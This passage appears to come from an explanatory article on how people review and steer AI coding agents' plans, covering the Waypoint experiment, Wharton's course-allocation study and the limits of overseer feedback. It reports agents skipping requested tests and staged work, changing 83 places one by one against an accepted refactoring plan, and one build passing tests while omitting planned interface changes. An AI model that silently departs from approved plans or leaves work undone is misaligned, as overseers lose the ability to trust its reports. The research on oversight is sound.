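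*Waypoint* is designed to make better use of limited attention. It separates what the agent found in the code from what the agent is assuming, shows important decisions alongside the alternatives the agent rejected, and hides technical details until the user asks for them. Each stage of the plan ends with checks that the agent or a person must perform. The user can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or add a check, then send all the feedback at once to get a revised plan.

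Each programmer planned one new feature with *Waypoint* and another with the normal plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Both features were for Karakeep, a program for saving bookmarks. Felder and colleagues varied the order and the pairing of features with tools, then had agents implement all 32 accepted plans without further human help:

| | Normal plan mode | *Waypoint* |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
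| Requests for tests, checks or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Requests about how the plan was presented | 12 | 7 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Assessable requests from accepted plans that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to implement the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
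| Average cost of implementing the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

With *Waypoint*, people spent more effort on what the software should do and how to check it, and less on making the plan readable. One participant asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a display of the time remaining, and the agent built this as requested. The original task did not specify a period, and an accept/reject prompt would have given the participant no way to request these details.

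It is less clear whether the extra ten minutes produced better software. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behavior, but so did 16 that agents wrote without a plan, so reviewing a plan made no measurable difference to the behavior tested. However, the tests did not cover the visible interface, and one implementation from the normal plan mode passed them all despite omitting the planned web and mobile changes.

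*Waypoint*'s instruction to attach evidence to each completed check may also explain why its agents carried out participants' requests more reliably. Six of the seven requests that agents failed to carry out in the normal mode concerned tests, final verification or working in small stages. An agent that has to document its tests is more likely to run them, however carefully the person reviewed the plan. The experiment compared two complete systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the review screen from that of the instructions to the agent.

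Participants were more willing to let the agent proceed after using *Waypoint*, and 15 of 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their quiz scores did not differ significantly. The quiz had three questions, two of them about the existing code, so it could have missed a better understanding of the plan. Still, a well-organized plan may increase confidence more than understanding, which would matter because confidence leads people to press "Accept".

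*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with AI agents for everyday tasks, found that people who can change a plan may still miss its flaws. All the initial plans for the high-risk tasks had flaws, but many people considered them trustworthy, whether or not they could help with the planning. In one task, people who took part in the planning were worse at matching their trust to the plan's quality than people who received an automatic plan. There was no significant difference of this kind in the other tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence that involvement usually makes people worse judges.

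### Can people use a more expressive format?

In theory, people should get better results when they can say more. In 2008, the computer scientists Michael Benisch, Norman Sadeh and Tuomas Sandholm studied *mechanisms*, which are rules that turn people's reports into an outcome, such as the rules of an auction. They proved that as people gain more ways to influence the outcome, an upper limit on its efficiency rises until full efficiency is possible. In some cases, a small increase in what people can express raises the limit enormously. But this limit assumes the best case, in which everyone knows their preferences and reports them in the most useful way.

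Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested how close real people come to this. The Wharton business school was considering a new way to assign courses. Students would give each course a value from 1 to 100 and could adjust the value of any pair. A student who wanted only one of two accounting courses, for example, could subtract points from schedules that included both. A computer would use these values to rank all possible schedules and give each student the best one that fit within their budget of points.

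In the experiment, 132 Wharton students used both the new system and the school's existing auction to choose from 25 real course sections. They then said which schedule they preferred in up to 19 pairs of complete schedules. These choices contradicted the values they had entered in 15.6% of 1,661 comparisons, and in 7.9% of those where they reported a strong preference.

The mistakes reduced the new system's benefit but did not eliminate it. According to the values students entered, 79 of them got a better schedule from the new system and 35 from the auction. When students compared the two schedules directly, 56 consistently preferred the one from the new system and 42 the one from the auction, so the new system's lead was 14 students rather than 44. Wharton adopted the system, and the share of students who called course allocation effective rose from 24% in the auction's last year to 53%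 in the new system's first year.

Students were worst at stating amounts, that is, how much more they valued one course than another. In some comparisons, the order of a student's values was enough to determine which schedule should win, as when one contained their first, third and fifth choices and the other their second, fourth and sixth. Other comparisons depended on the exact numbers, such as two favorite courses and three mediocre ones against five good ones, and contradictions were 21 percentage points more common in these. These comparisons also tended to be closer calls, but a gap of 15 points remained after Budish and Kessler controlled for the difference in value between the two schedules.

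Some of the contradictions may not have been reporting mistakes. Budish and Kessler treat the direct choice as the student's true preference, but choosing is also a format, and people can weigh features differently when choosing than when assigning values. People are also inconsistent when choosing. Students who had received two different schedules compared them at the beginning and again at the end, and 17 of 115 did not choose the same one both times. This inconsistency accounts for some of the contradictions, but it is less likely to explain why they were so much more common when the exact numbers mattered.

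The median student made no adjustments for pairs of courses, even though the system allowed them. Some students may have had no preferences about pairs, while others may not have thought of any or may not have considered them worth the effort of entering. Similarly, if an overseer leaves an optional comment box on an approval prompt empty, a developer cannot assume that the approval had no conditions.

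### Too much to read, exaggeration and misreading

When a format lets overseers say more, it often gives them more to read. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. They saw a list of every step along with summaries, and they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues stopped reading their agents' reasoning because it took too long or contained too much information. Adding detail to a prompt may therefore reduce how much of it an overseer reads.

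Overseers who state an amount can also exaggerate it. Suppose four overseers would each pay $2 to get answer B over answer A, and a fifth would pay $5 to get A over B. B is better by $3. If the fifth overseer claims that A is worth $20 more, A comes out $12 ahead. In a simple vote, the fifth overseer could not have changed the result. Rescaling each person's amounts would help with someone who exaggerates about everything, but much less with someone who exaggerates only about one political topic. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying a fixed budget, which would force people who claimed a large amount for one improvement to spend less on others. Paid labelers usually have little reason to exaggerate, but users who know that their answers will shape a chatbot may have a strong one.

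Free text has the opposite weakness, because the system can misinterpret a completely honest comment. The agents in the *Waypoint* experiment were good at the first step, turning comments into a revised plan. Of the 137 requests, questions and other remarks that participants made in both conditions, only two called for a change that did not appear in the accepted plan. The overseer can also check this step by reading the revised plan before any code changes.

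Carrying out the plan was less reliable. In the normal plan mode, one participant asked the agent to reorganize the code so that it would not have to change 83 places individually. The accepted plan included this, but the agent connected only one of the places to the new component it created and changed the others one by one across 34 files. In a *Waypoint* session, the agent ordered a list in a way that the accepted plan had ruled out. Both plans recorded what the participants wanted, so rereading them would not have revealed the problem.
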